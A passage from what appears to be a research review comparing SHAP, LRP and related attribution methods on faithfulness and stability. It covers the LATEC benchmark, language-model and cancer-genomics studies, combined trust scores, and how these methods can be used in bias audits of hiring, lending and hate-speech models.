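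Replacing features with averages can also create impossible network traffic. For example, if a test replaces only the maximum packet length, the new maximum may be smaller than the minimum. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if a faithfulness score depends on the model's response to such inputs, two models that respond identically to all valid traffic can get different scores.

### Random outputs from language models

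The Shapley formula assumes that the same coalition always produces the same output, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, prove that the attributions then need not sum to the output minus the baseline.

Suppose a language model suggests a diagnosis from two symptoms, A and B. The score for each coalition of symptoms measures how closely the model's answer matches its answer to the full list. The score is 0 with no symptoms, 0.5 with B alone and 1 with both. With A alone, it is 0.4 on one call and 0.6 on another. Calculating the attributions requires the score for A alone twice, once for each symptom.

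| Score used for A alone | Attribution of A | Attribution of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for A's attribution, 0.6 for B's | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 for both | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.6 for both | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

Caching, which stores the first result for each coalition and reuses it, restores the correct sum. But the two cached versions rank the symptoms in opposite orders. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is. An irrelevant symptom can also get a non-zero attribution, because the answers with and without it come from different calls.

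Averaging the scores from several model calls per coalition makes the attributions steadier, but it doesn't restore the exact sum if the calculation makes new calls each time it needs a coalition's score. Storing each coalition's average and reusing it would do both. Ten symptoms give 1,024 coalitions, so ten calls for each would total 10,240, the same number as the basic method without caching.

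Naudot and colleagues tried their methods on lists of symptoms with one model, GPT-4.1 mini. Of the alternatives they tested, caching most consistently gave attributions similar to the uncached ones. But the uncached attributions are random too, so similarity to them is weak evidence of accuracy.

### SHAP on features inside a language model

Researchers also apply SHAP to a model's internal features. One way to get such features is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a language model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for a middle layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used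 SHAP to explain the probes. For the linear probe, the Shapley values were exact for a fixed background of 100 texts.

They then changed individual features inside GPT-2 and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP values correlated with the size of these effects at 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural-network probe. SHAP did not reliably predict whether a feature made GPT-2 more positive or more negative. On the neural-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods was a poor guide to whether their scores matched the measured effects in GPT-2.

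SHAP explained a probe's prediction, while the interventions measured GPT-2's choice of words, so these results don't mean that SHAP misdescribed the probes. A probe may use a feature associated with positive reviews that GPT-2 hardly uses when choosing between the two words. Measuring how the same interventions change the probe's output would test SHAP's faithfulness more directly.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. SHAP identified the changed features with an AUC of 0.79 when they added a positive or negative clause, but the AUC was 0.52, close to chance, when they removed the sentence's only emotional word. They suggest that removing a word spreads small changes over many features.

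The baseline may be another reason. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 in the linear probe, an average activation of 0.1 and an activation of 3 when its word is present. Its SHAP value is 5.8 with the word and −0.2 without it, so the explanation barely reflects the word's absence. Using the original sentence as the baseline would give the removed feature a large negative value. Xie and Al-Moubayed avoided this because the attributions would then be proportional to the changes in activation, and the test would partly assume its own result.

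## What studies that score both methods have found

The few studies that can test the common generalization that LRP is more faithful and SHAP is more stable don't support it. Such a test requires scoring both methods on both criteria, using the same models and inputs.

### The LATEC benchmark

The largest direct comparison is LATEC, a benchmark presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024). It covers 17 explanation methods applied to ordinary images, volumes (three-dimensional scans) and point clouds (three-dimensional shapes stored as sets of points). For each kind of input, it uses three datasets, two convolutional network designs (which scan an input for local patterns) and one transformer. Klein and colleagues produced 326,790 heatmaps and 378,000 scores. They used 11 metrics for faithfulness, 6 for input stability and 3 for complexity, which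 is low when a few inputs hold most of the attribution.

LRP used the epsilon and gamma rules for convolutional networks, and for transformers it used a rule that keeps only positive contributions. The three SHAP variants tested were GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP and a version of KernelSHAP that treats groups of pixels as single features. The table gives each method's average rank across the metrics for each criterion, where 1 is best.

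| Input | Criterion | LRP | KernelSHAP | GradientSHAP | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (17 methods) | Faithfulness | 12.5 | 14.3 | about 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Images | Input stability | 11.2 | 14.5 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| Volumes (17 methods) | Faithfulness | 13.0 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| Volumes | Input stability | 11.3 | 14.5 | 5.3 | 9.8 |
| Point clouds (14 methods) | Faithfulness | 9.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
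| Point clouds | Input stability | 5.7 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 |

The shorthand that LRP is more faithful and SHAP more stable was wrong in all nine comparisons, which covered three SHAP variants on images, volumes and point clouds. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP beat LRP on both criteria for images and volumes, while LRP beat KernelSHAP on both for images. On point clouds, all three SHAP variants were more faithful than LRP but less stable.

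Klein and colleagues think LRP did poorly because it gives nearly all of the attribution to a very small set of features. Such a set leaves out features that matter to the model, which lowers faithfulness, and can change quickly when the input changes, which lowers stability. The complexity scores fit this explanation. On images, LRP ranked first on all three. On point clouds, its average complexity rank was only 5.3 out of 14, and its stability was much better. But LRP also had the worst average faithfulness rank of all 14 methods there, so small sets can't be the whole explanation.

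The choice of LRP rules may also be part of the explanation. LRP's ranking differed considerably between convolutional networks and transformers, especially for volumes and point clouds, and the averages combine both architectures. For transformers, Klein and colleagues recommend a method that combines relevance with attention weights instead of the LRP version they tested. AttnLRP was not among their 17 methods. They also tuned each method's settings by looking at the heatmaps, which favours settings that produce plausible heatmaps over settings that produce faithful ones. When Maeß and colleagues tuned LRP's gamma rule on handwritten digits, LRP almost matched sampled Shapley values on pixel-flipping.

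LATEC is strong evidence that LRP is not generally more faithful, but it doesn't show how well LRP can perform with carefully chosen propagation rules. Average ranks also don't show how large the differences were, so two methods several places apart may have had similar scores.

### How the metric changes LATEC's ranking

The six stability metrics disagree about whether LRP or GradientSHAP is more stable:

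| Stability metric | Images: LRP | Images: GradientSHAP | Volumes: LRP | Volumes: GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz ratio | 6 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Max-sensitivity | 6 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Continuity | 10 | 6 | 14 | 13 |
| Relative input stability | 15 | 1 | 17 | 2 |
| Relative output stability | 15 | 1 | 17 | 2 |
| Relative representation stability | 15 | 1 | 17 | 3 |

On volumes, LRP was the most stable of the 17 methods by the local Lipschitz ratio but the least stable by all three relative scores. It was more stable than GradientSHAP by max-sensitivity but less stable by relative input stability, so the conclusion of a study that used only one of these two scores would have depended on which it chose.

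A likely reason is that relative scores magnify changes in attributions that are close to zero, as most of LRP's are. Absolute scores favour methods with small attributions. The three relative scores also rank the methods almost identically, so averaging all six metrics counts much the same result three times.

A method's faithfulness rank also depends on the metric. On images, LRP ranked first on LATEC's sufficiency metric and between 11th and 16th on the other ten faithfulness metrics.

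For volumes, three of the faithfulness metrics rank all 17 methods in the same order, which is close to their order in the results table. This suggests that the methods tied on these metrics and that the ranks mean little. Without these three metrics, LRP's average rank for volumes improves only from 13.0 to about 12.3, which is still behind every SHAP variant.

Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting how much they disagree. They also advise against using one SHAP variant to represent the others. The table of average ranks supports this advice, since GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP are about nine places apart on faithfulness and ten on input stability for images.

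### Six methods on five language models

Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025) give the shorthand some support in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*. They trained TinyBERT, BERT base, BERT large, XLM-R large and DeBERTa-xlarge to recognise the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. They then compared LRP (with the epsilon rule), SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, Input × Gradient and a method that displays attention weights. The table shows the range of scores across the five models.

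| Score | Reviews: LRP | Reviews: SHAP | Tweets: LRP | Tweets: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attributions after a change to the text (lower is better) | 0.32–0.91 | 0.04–0.21 | 0.34–0.82 | 0.03–0.20 |
| "Consistency" between random seeds (higher is better) | 0.94–0.99 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.83–0.93 |
| Difference between explanations of different classes (higher is better) | 0.58–0.94 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.71–0.94 | 0.54–0.67 |
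| Agreement with human annotators (higher is better) | 0.20–0.64 | 0.41–0.66 | 0.37–0.72 | 0.52–0.73 |

The first row shows input stability, which Mersha and colleagues measured by masking, removing or replacing words and calculating the average change in each word's attribution. LRP's attributions changed 4 to 16 times as much as SHAP's, depending on the model and dataset.

This gap is only weak evidence that SHAP has better input stability. The formula doesn't rescale the attributions, so the scores depend on each method's units. It also counts a removed word's whole attribution as a change, although Mersha and colleagues say that the score covers only words present in both versions of the text. If "superb" has an attribution of 0.6 and the test removes it, the formula adds 0.6 to the total, which no method could have avoided.

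To compute the consistency score, Mersha and colleagues compared two models trained with different seeds. For each text, they measured how far apart the models' attention weights were and how far apart their explanations were, then correlated the two distances across all texts. A high score means that explanations differ more when attention differs more. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure retraining stability, because a method can score well even if its explanations change completely after retraining. LRP scored slightly higher than SHAP in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The attention display scored 0.9999 every time, as expected, because it shows the same weights that the test uses as its standard.

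None of the four scores measures faithfulness, so the study can't show whether LRP's less stable explanations were more faithful. The human-agreement score measures plausibility, because it relies on the words that three machine-learning experts marked as important in 100 texts from each dataset. SHAP did better in seven of the ten combinations, and LRP did better on TinyBERT for both datasets and on BERT base for tweets.

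### Recommending each method for a different task

None of these direct comparisons recommends one method for bias audits and the other for forensic use. The closest recommendation is in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods for high-dimensional transcriptome-based cancer survival* (Zuo, Yang and Zhao, 2026), which recommends DeepSHAP for finding new genes linked to survival and LRP for checking a model against established biology.

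In one study, researchers trained neural networks to predict survival from the activity of 2,000 genes, using data on 6,248 patients with 15 types of cancer. For each type, they trained 50 networks on different splits of the data and listed the 100 genes that each explanation method ranked highest. They tested LRP with the epsilon rule ($\varepsilon = 0.000001$), DeepSHAP with the training set as its baseline, GradientSHAP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and permutation importance.

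Zuo and colleagues compared the lists on three criteria:

- **Link to survival:** They counted the genes on each list that had a statistically significant association with survival when tested individually. DeepSHAP had the highest median, 37.5, and LRP's was 31.6% lower.
- **Database support:** They counted how often the genes appeared in four databases of cancer genes and drug targets. LRP came first with a median of 139.5 hits, which can exceed 100 because one gene may be in several databases. DeepSHAP came second.
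- **Retraining stability:** They measured how much the lists overlapped between networks. DeepSHAP came first and LRP third.

The stability score, called the Kuncheva index, is 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for identical lists. On one type of brain tumour, DeepSHAP's median was just over 0.41, the highest of the six methods. Two lists of 100 genes drawn at random from 2,000 would share five on average, so an index of 0.41 corresponds to about 44 shared genes. Even with the most stable method, more than half of the genes on the list changed from one network to the next.

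These results support choosing DeepSHAP over LRP if stability under retraining matters most, at least with this LRP rule. They support the rest of the recommendation less strongly, because neither of the other criteria tests faithfulness. A gene may be associated with survival even though the network doesn't use it. The network may also use a gene that matters only in combination with others, which the test of individual genes would miss.

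LRP's lead in database support is also less impressive than it looks. Permutation importance had a median of 122 hits, even though its gene lists overlapped hardly more than random lists would, so an almost random selection of genes gets most of the hits. Zuo and colleagues note that LRP tends to pick well-known cancer genes. If it does so regardless of what the network has learned, its agreement with the databases isn't evidence that the network uses those genes.

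They describe LRP as suited to "retrospective mechanistic validation", by which they mean checking a list of genes against existing knowledge. This differs from forensic use, despite the similar-sounding term, because a forensic investigator needs to know what one model did with one input, whether or not it fits existing knowledge.

### Studies that leave out one of the methods

The shorthand may appeal partly because some studies tested only one of the two methods. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) found LRP more faithful than integrated gradients, Gradient × Input and an attention-based method on every network it tested, but it did not include SHAP. The study also used the same faithfulness test to choose the best LRP rules for each network, which gave LRP several chances to score well.

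SHAP has scored highest in similar comparisons that did not include LRP. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* compared it with versions of LIME and Grad-CAM on tissue images. Deleting the regions that SHAP ranked highest lowered the model's output by an average of 0.61, the largest fall of any method, followed by 0.57 for Grad-CAM++. The difference is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.09. Combining these two studies would not give a valid comparison of LRP with SHAP, because they used different models, data and comparison methods.

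Other studies test DeepLIFT, which, like LRP, passes values backwards through a network. In the network-intrusion study by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, SHAP had a higher faithfulness correlation than DeepLIFT, although SHAP's baseline may have helped. The two methods tied on repeatability because each selected the same top features in every run.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, used DeepLIFT to explain neural networks on five tabular datasets because it had been more consistent than other suitable methods in preliminary experiments. They also cite earlier work that found that LIME and SHAP lacked robustness. They measured input stability by comparing the feature ranking for one case with the rankings for similar cases that had the same prediction. But their main experiment used a different explanation method for each type of model, so differences in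 stability could come from either the method or the model.

Even if DeepLIFT clearly outperformed SHAP, that would be little evidence about LRP's stability. At the kink in the worked example, basic LRP's attributions jump from about 0.5 to zero. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline divides only the actual change in output among the inputs, so its attributions start at about 0.005 and barely change. In this respect, DeepLIFT is more like SHAP than like LRP.

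### Combined trust scores

Another way to choose between methods is to combine faithfulness and stability into one number. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a Trust Score:

$$T = \alpha R + (1 - \alpha) F$$

Here $R$ is input stability, $F$ is faithfulness and $\alpha$ is the weight on stability, which defaults to 0.5. They suggest a higher $\alpha$ for explanations aimed at non-technical staff and a lower one for regulators, who need to know what the model does.

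They tested SHAP and LIME, but not LRP, on models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the top $k$ features with their averages and calculated

$$F_k = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus T_k})|}{|f(x)|}$$

then averaged the results over several values of $k$. According to Ralinirina and colleagues, a value near 1 means that removing the top features noticeably changes the prediction. The formula gives the opposite result, because $F_k$ is 1 when removing them changes nothing.

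The published scores follow the formula. For the neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the output by an average of 1.6%, compared with 16.1% for SHAP's top three. This suggests that SHAP found more influential features, but LIME got the higher faithfulness score and the higher Trust Score. Using the change in output itself as the measure of faithfulness reverses the winner:

| Neural network, equal weights | SHAP | LIME |
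|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.694 | 0.738 |
| Faithfulness according to the formula | 0.764 | 0.885 |
| Published Trust Score | 0.729 | 0.812 |
| Average relative change in output | 0.236 | 0.115 |
| Trust Score using the change in output | 0.465 | 0.427 |

A combined score would still depend on its weights if the formula were correct. *An Explainable Attention-Enhanced Deep Learning Model for Memory-Forensic Malware Detection* provides suitable numbers for a small calculation. The study explains a model that looks for malicious software in a computer's memory. Removing top-ranked features changed the predicted probability by 0.362 for SHAP and 0.469 for LIME, while the stability of the top ten features was 0.888 for SHAP and 0.731 for LIME. Combining these numbers gives:

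| Weight on stability | SHAP | LIME | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.49 | 0.53 | LIME |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.60 | SHAP |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.67 | SHAP |

SHAP has the higher combined score whenever stability gets more than about 41% of the weight. But if an evaluator first divides each score by the better method's score on that criterion, LIME scores higher at equal weights, 0.91 to 0.89. The study doesn't combine the scores. It warns against treating the deletion result as a complete measure of faithfulness, and notes that the stability tests varied the background data for SHAP but the random seed for LIME.

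The weights given to faithfulness and stability affect the choice between LRP and SHAP only when each method ranks better on one criterion. On LATEC's images, GradientSHAP had the better average rank on both criteria, so no weighting could put LRP ahead. On point clouds, LRP's weighted average rank is better than KernelSHAP's if stability gets more than about 42% of the weight.

The same applies to the cancer study. Zuo and colleagues rescaled each criterion so that the best method scored 1 and the worst scored 0, then added the three scores. DeepSHAP totaled 2.571 and LRP totaled 1.692. DeepSHAP came first on two criteria, so it must have scored 0.571 on the third, database support. LRP scored 1 on database support and 0.692 on the other two criteria combined. If those two share the remaining weight equally, LRP overtakes DeepSHAP once database support has more than about 60% of the weight.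 Someone who mainly wants agreement with known biology could choose such a weighting, but LRP would then win on plausibility, without any test of its faithfulness.

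## Choosing an explanation method for a bias audit

A bias auditor has to establish whether a model relies on a protected trait, such as race or sex, or on a proxy for one, such as a postcode. The finding has to cover many decisions and every relevant group, and another auditor with the same model and data should be able to reproduce it.

### Unequal outcomes and their sources

Auditors usually start with selection rates. If a hiring model advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 0.70, below the 0.80 minimum set by the "four-fifths rule" used in the United States. The ratio shows that outcomes are unequal, but not which features cause the difference.

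Attributions can help with that, but looking up the attribution of the protected trait isn't enough. *FairLint-DL* (2026) presents a tool for testing neural networks for discrimination. In a network trained on US census records, race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, yet one racial group received favourable predictions at 56% of the other's rate. Both numbers can be right, because the network can produce unequal outcomes through proxies, which are features correlated with race. The paper suggests this explanation, but the two numbers alone can't show whether the gap comes from proxies or from legitimate differences in qualifications.

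It is more informative to compare attributions between groups. SHAP values for one prediction sum to the output minus a fixed starting point, so the difference between two groups' average outputs is the sum of the differences in their average attributions:

$$\bar{f}_A - \bar{f}_B = \sum_i \bigl( \bar{\phi}_{i,A} - \bar{\phi}_{i,B} \bigr)$$

Suppose group A's average risk score is 10 points higher than group B's, with 6 points coming from income, 3 from postcode and 1 from debt. The auditor then knows to examine how the model uses postcodes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) traces the idea of splitting the gap by feature to a 2020 workshop paper by Lundberg and restates it as a test of whether each feature's Shapley values are independent of the protected trait.

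This comparison can also reveal unequal treatment behind equal outcomes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. Both get the loan, so selection rates would not show that the model penalises one of them more heavily for debt.

LRP is less convenient for comparing groups. The network's bias terms absorb some of the relevance, so the differences in LRP attributions may not add up to the gap between the groups, and the auditor has to report the bias terms' share separately. LRP also needs the model's weights, which a vendor may refuse to provide.

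Some audit methods compare groups without using attributions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) measures where in the range of a feature, such as monthly income, a model treats groups differently. According to the paper, these measurements should not be read as ordinary feature importance.

### The stability an audit needs

A finding must be repeatable for other auditors to confirm it. Audits average over many cases, which reduces the effect of noise in single attributions. If independent sampling noise has a standard deviation of 3 points per case, the average over 10,000 cases has a standard error of 0.03 points.

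However, averaging doesn't remove every error. If all cases use the same background sample, the error from that sample stays in the average. Averaging absolute values can also make noise look like importance. If a feature the model never uses has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, its mean absolute attribution will be about 2.4 points, however many cases the auditor includes. Auditors can at least make their results reproducible by recording the random seed, the background sample and the cases.

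Input stability matters less than faithfulness in a bias audit. A high stability score can even be a bad sign if changing an applicant's recorded sex changes the model's output but not the explanation.

Stability can't make up for a lack of faithfulness. Suppose a noisy method detects a model's reliance on a proxy in half of all runs. The chance that ten independent runs all miss it is about 1 in 1,000. A perfectly repeatable method that assigns the proxy no importance will miss it all ten times, and the ten matching reports will look like strong evidence that the model is fair. For example, the LRP analysis of the telephone company's network ranked senior-citizen status in a tie for last place. If the network does rely on age, repeating that analysis would never reveal it.

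*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines consistent errors of this kind in explanations of text models, where a method favours certain words or positions. A method that favoured early words, for example, would underrate gendered words at the end of sentences.

### Retraining and the fairness-audit corollary

Whether an audit needs explanations that are stable under retraining depends on what its conclusion covers. *The Attribution Impossibility* applies its theorem about collinear features to audits. Suppose postcode is a proxy for race and is collinear with income, and an audit flags postcode if SHAP ranks it above income. According to the paper's fairness-audit corollary, if the two features have similar importance on average, whether postcode is flagged depends on the training seed, with a 50% chance either way. Two audits of separately trained models would then disagree half the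 time.

The corollary's definition of "similar" is too broad for this conclusion. For an audit of one model, it allows the average difference in importance to be almost 1.96 times its standard deviation between models, if the auditor uses the paper's usual threshold. The paper's own flip-rate formula gives these results:

| Average difference ÷ standard deviation | Chance that an audit ranks the features in their average order | Chance that two audits disagree |
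|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 1.96 | 97.5% | 5% |

The two outcomes are therefore equally likely only if the features are equally important on average. In the paper's lending example, instability didn't rise steadily with correlation. Between models, 20% of denial reasons changed at a correlation of 0.3, none at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% at 0.9.

An auditor also needs to know how much the model relies on the postcode, not just whether the postcode ranks above income. Measuring the amount of reliance avoids a false disagreement when two models rank the features differently but both rely heavily on the postcode. If one model uses mostly income and the other mostly the postcode, the disagreement remains because the models do differ.

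An audit of one deployed model concerns only that model, so it doesn't need explanations that stay stable across retraining. This is the main reply to the corollary. If postcode drives a bank's decisions, the bank can't defend them by pointing out that another random seed would have produced a model that uses income. Two auditors with the same weights, cases and settings should still get the same result, which is consistent with the corollary.

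Retraining matters if the conclusion covers later versions or the whole training process. A lender that retrains its model every month can't assume that January's audit still holds in June. The same problem arises when auditors train a substitute because they can't access the deployed model. The FairLint-DL tool trains such a substitute, and *FairLint-DL* acknowledges that the bias the tool detects may differ from the production model's. If features are collinear, the substitute may rely on a different proxy than the deployed model does.

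When features are collinear, auditors should examine several trained models and report how much the attributions vary between them. An average postcode attribution of 2 points could mean 2 points in every model, or 10 points in one model out of five and none in the others. Summing the attributions of collinear features gives a steadier number but hides whether the model uses income, which may be a lawful criterion, or a proxy for race such as postcode.

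### Detecting biased hate-speech predictions

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether attributions reveal bias in hate-speech detection. They used two collections of online comments, five language models and 16 variants of attribution methods, including KernelSHAP but not LRP. For each comment that mentioned a race, gender or religion, they replaced the identity words with those of another group and measured the change in the model's output:

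$$\mathrm{Unfairness}(x) = \Bigl| f(x) - \frac{1}{|G'|} \sum_{g' \in G'} f(x^{(g')}) \Bigr|$$

Here $G'$ is the set of other groups and $x^{(g')}$ is the comment rewritten to mention group $g'$. This unfairness was then correlated with the largest absolute attribution among the comment's identity words. A high correlation means the attributions help find biased predictions.

The table shows results for race. Occlusion deletes one word at a time and records the change in output. Gradient methods produce many numbers per word. The researchers combined these either by averaging them or by taking the length of the vector they form, which ignores their signs.

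| Method | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: correlation with unfairness | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation with unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 20.05 | 0.27 |
| Gradient, length | 4.82 | 0.50 | 12.30 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 10.68 | 0.45 | 14.21 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 0.21 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

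The best methods helped find biased predictions. Wang and colleagues flagged the half of Qwen3-4B's 4,000 race-related predictions with the highest gradient attributions for identity words. Average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in that half and 0.09 in the rest.

KernelSHAP did poorly, but this is weak evidence against Shapley values because it probably evaluated too few coalitions to estimate them accurately. It took less than half as long per comment as occlusion, which runs the model about once per word. Occlusion had an advantage because it deletes an identity word and records the change in output, which is similar to how the target is computed, by replacing the word and recording the change.

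Wang and colleagues conclude that faithfulness has no clear link to the ability to detect bias. Their scores support this for BERT, where comprehensiveness and bias detection have a rank correlation of −0.04 across 15 method variants. But for Qwen3-4B the correlation is 0.56, which suggests a moderate link. They point out that comprehensiveness tests the ranking of all words, whereas the bias test concerns only identity words. The more relevant faithfulness test for a bias audit is therefore to change the protected trait and check whether its attribution predicts the effect.

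Attributions were less useful for choosing the fairest model. The researchers compared seven versions of each BERT-type model and four ways of prompting each larger model. No attribution method consistently ranked them as well as measuring unfairness on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, which often took less computation. The researchers suggest that training a model to be less biased also changes how its attributions behave, which makes them hard to compare between models.

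Wang and colleagues also used attributions to reduce bias, by penalising high attributions on identity words during training. With integrated gradients, the gap between racial groups in BERT's false-negative rate fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 79% to 78%. But when they chose the penalty's strength to equalise false-positive rates, the gap in those rates rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points.

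Penalizing attributions during training could make a model's reliance on identity words harder to detect instead of reducing it. Occlusion and most length-based gradient methods still detected bias after this training, but attention-based explanations became much worse at detecting it, especially when the penalty had used attention. Auditors should therefore ask which explanation method the developers used in the penalty and choose a different one. Developers can also deliberately manipulate explanations to hide discrimination, as Popoola and Sheppard describe.

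### Explanations that are worse for one group

Comparing attributions between groups is misleading if the method explains one group's predictions less well. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six methods for such differences, including SHAP but not LRP. They used the methods to explain five language models' predictions for male and female texts, and scored the explanations on faithfulness, input stability and complexity.

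Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, score and random seed, 72.4% showed a statistically significant gender difference. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional threshold for a small effect. That share was 59% for SHAP and 49% for integrated gradients, the lowest of the six methods.

Differences were most common when the task was to identify the gender in a sentence. The sentences came in pairs that were identical except for words like "he" and "she", so gender determined the answer. Differences were less common on criminal-justice records converted to text, where 63% of runs still showed a significant difference in comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

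Dhaini and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the balanced sentence pairs, and more than 80% of runs still showed a significant difference. They conclude that explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparity. Training from scratch rules out bias inherited from earlier training data, but the models could still be the cause. If a model is more confident about "she" than "he", deleting "she" can lower its output more than deleting "he" does. They also found that different methods often favoured the same gender on a given model, which also suggests that the model is the cause.

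Auditors should calculate faithfulness scores separately for each group before comparing the groups' attributions. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) offers some evidence that more faithful explanations reduce gaps in faithfulness between groups. It tested written explanations by language models and found 19 differences in faithfulness between social groups, none of them in the two most faithful models. The less faithful models tended to replace the real reasons with plausible ones. In one case they correctly identified the top feature for 90% of men but only 65% of women, because the plausible feature was less often the most important one for women.

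### Decisions that a protected trait changed

A large attribution for a protected trait doesn't necessarily mean that the trait changed the decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested this with a logistic regression trained on US census records, in which an income above $50,000 stood for advancing in a hiring process. The model's inputs included sex, race and whether the person was over 40. For each of 14,653 test records, Barach replaced these protected traits with a baseline and measured the change in score:

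$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x_{P \to 0})$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $x_{P \to 0}$ is the record with the protected traits replaced. The decision changed for 8.0% of the records. Barach then compared how well several signals identified these decisions, using AUC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Size of the score change, $\lvert\Delta\rvert$ | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 0.883 |
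| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected traits' share of total attribution | 0.265 |

The share of attribution did worse than chance because it ignores the threshold. Suppose candidates need a score of 50 to advance, and protected traits lower two candidates' scores by 4 points each:

| Candidate | Score | Total size of all attributions | Protected share | Score without the 4-point penalty |
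|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 50% | 24, still rejected |
| B | 48 | 40 | 10% | 52, advances |

Candidate A has the higher share, but only B's decision changes.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Barach's warning against attribution sizes in general. Dividing by the total failed, but the best signal, $\Delta$, was also a kind of attribution, because for a linear score it equals the sum of the protected traits' attributions relative to the baseline.

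The high AUC also matters little in practice, because the two model runs needed to calculate $\Delta$ already show whether the decision changes. Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes would find 55% of the candidates who were rejected but would have advanced under the baseline. Listing those rejections directly would find all of them, and they make up only 0.9% of decisions.

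The baseline was also less favourable than some candidates' own traits. Barach says that it gives every candidate the privileged group's traits. If the model always favoured those traits, no one's score could fall, and every changed decision would go from rejection to advance. Only 0.9% of all decisions changed in that direction, so the other 7.1% that changed must have gone from advance to rejection. An auditor using this method should therefore check the baseline before counting harmed candidates.

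Attributions are still useful for explaining a changed decision, provided they match the size of the change. In Barach's example, protected traits lowered a rejected candidate's score by 38.1 points. The explanation, based on a linear approximation of the model, assigned 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race. These total 21.5, so the approximation left out nearly half of the effect.

Reversing all the changed decisions raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.80. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and working hours, which correlate with the protected traits. A test that changes only the listed traits can't detect reliance on unlisted proxies.

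### Whether people can see bias in explanations

Even a faithful explanation may not help a person recognise bias. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) showed 40 people LRP heatmaps from face-recognition models. One model had learned from a balanced set of synthetic faces. Two biased models had learned from data in which either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Each participant compared models 32 times.

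Participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when the biased model's training data showed dark-skinned faces only from the front. When the data instead showed light-skinned faces only from the front, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time. Their confidence was also a poor indicator of which model was fair.

This is good evidence that untrained people can't rely on LRP heatmaps to find this kind of bias, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps were unfaithful. A heatmap shows which parts of a face affected the output, not whether the model makes more mistakes on dark-skinned faces seen from the side. An auditor could test that directly by comparing error rates. Rodrigues and colleagues did not test SHAP, so the study doesn't favour either method.

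In a study with 48 comments, Wang and colleagues asked people to judge how much a prediction relied on racial bias. The correlation between these judgements and the measured unfairness was 0.43 for occlusion without signs, 0.34 for occlusion with signs and 0.25 for KernelSHAP. Forty-eight comments are too few to reliably tell these methods apart, but four of the six participants said explanations without signs helped them more.

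### What audit laws require

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an annual independent bias audit of automated tools used in hiring and promotion. The audits must report selection rates and impact ratios, according to Barach, so they don't need feature attributions. DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that in December 2025 the state comptroller found enforcement "ineffective".

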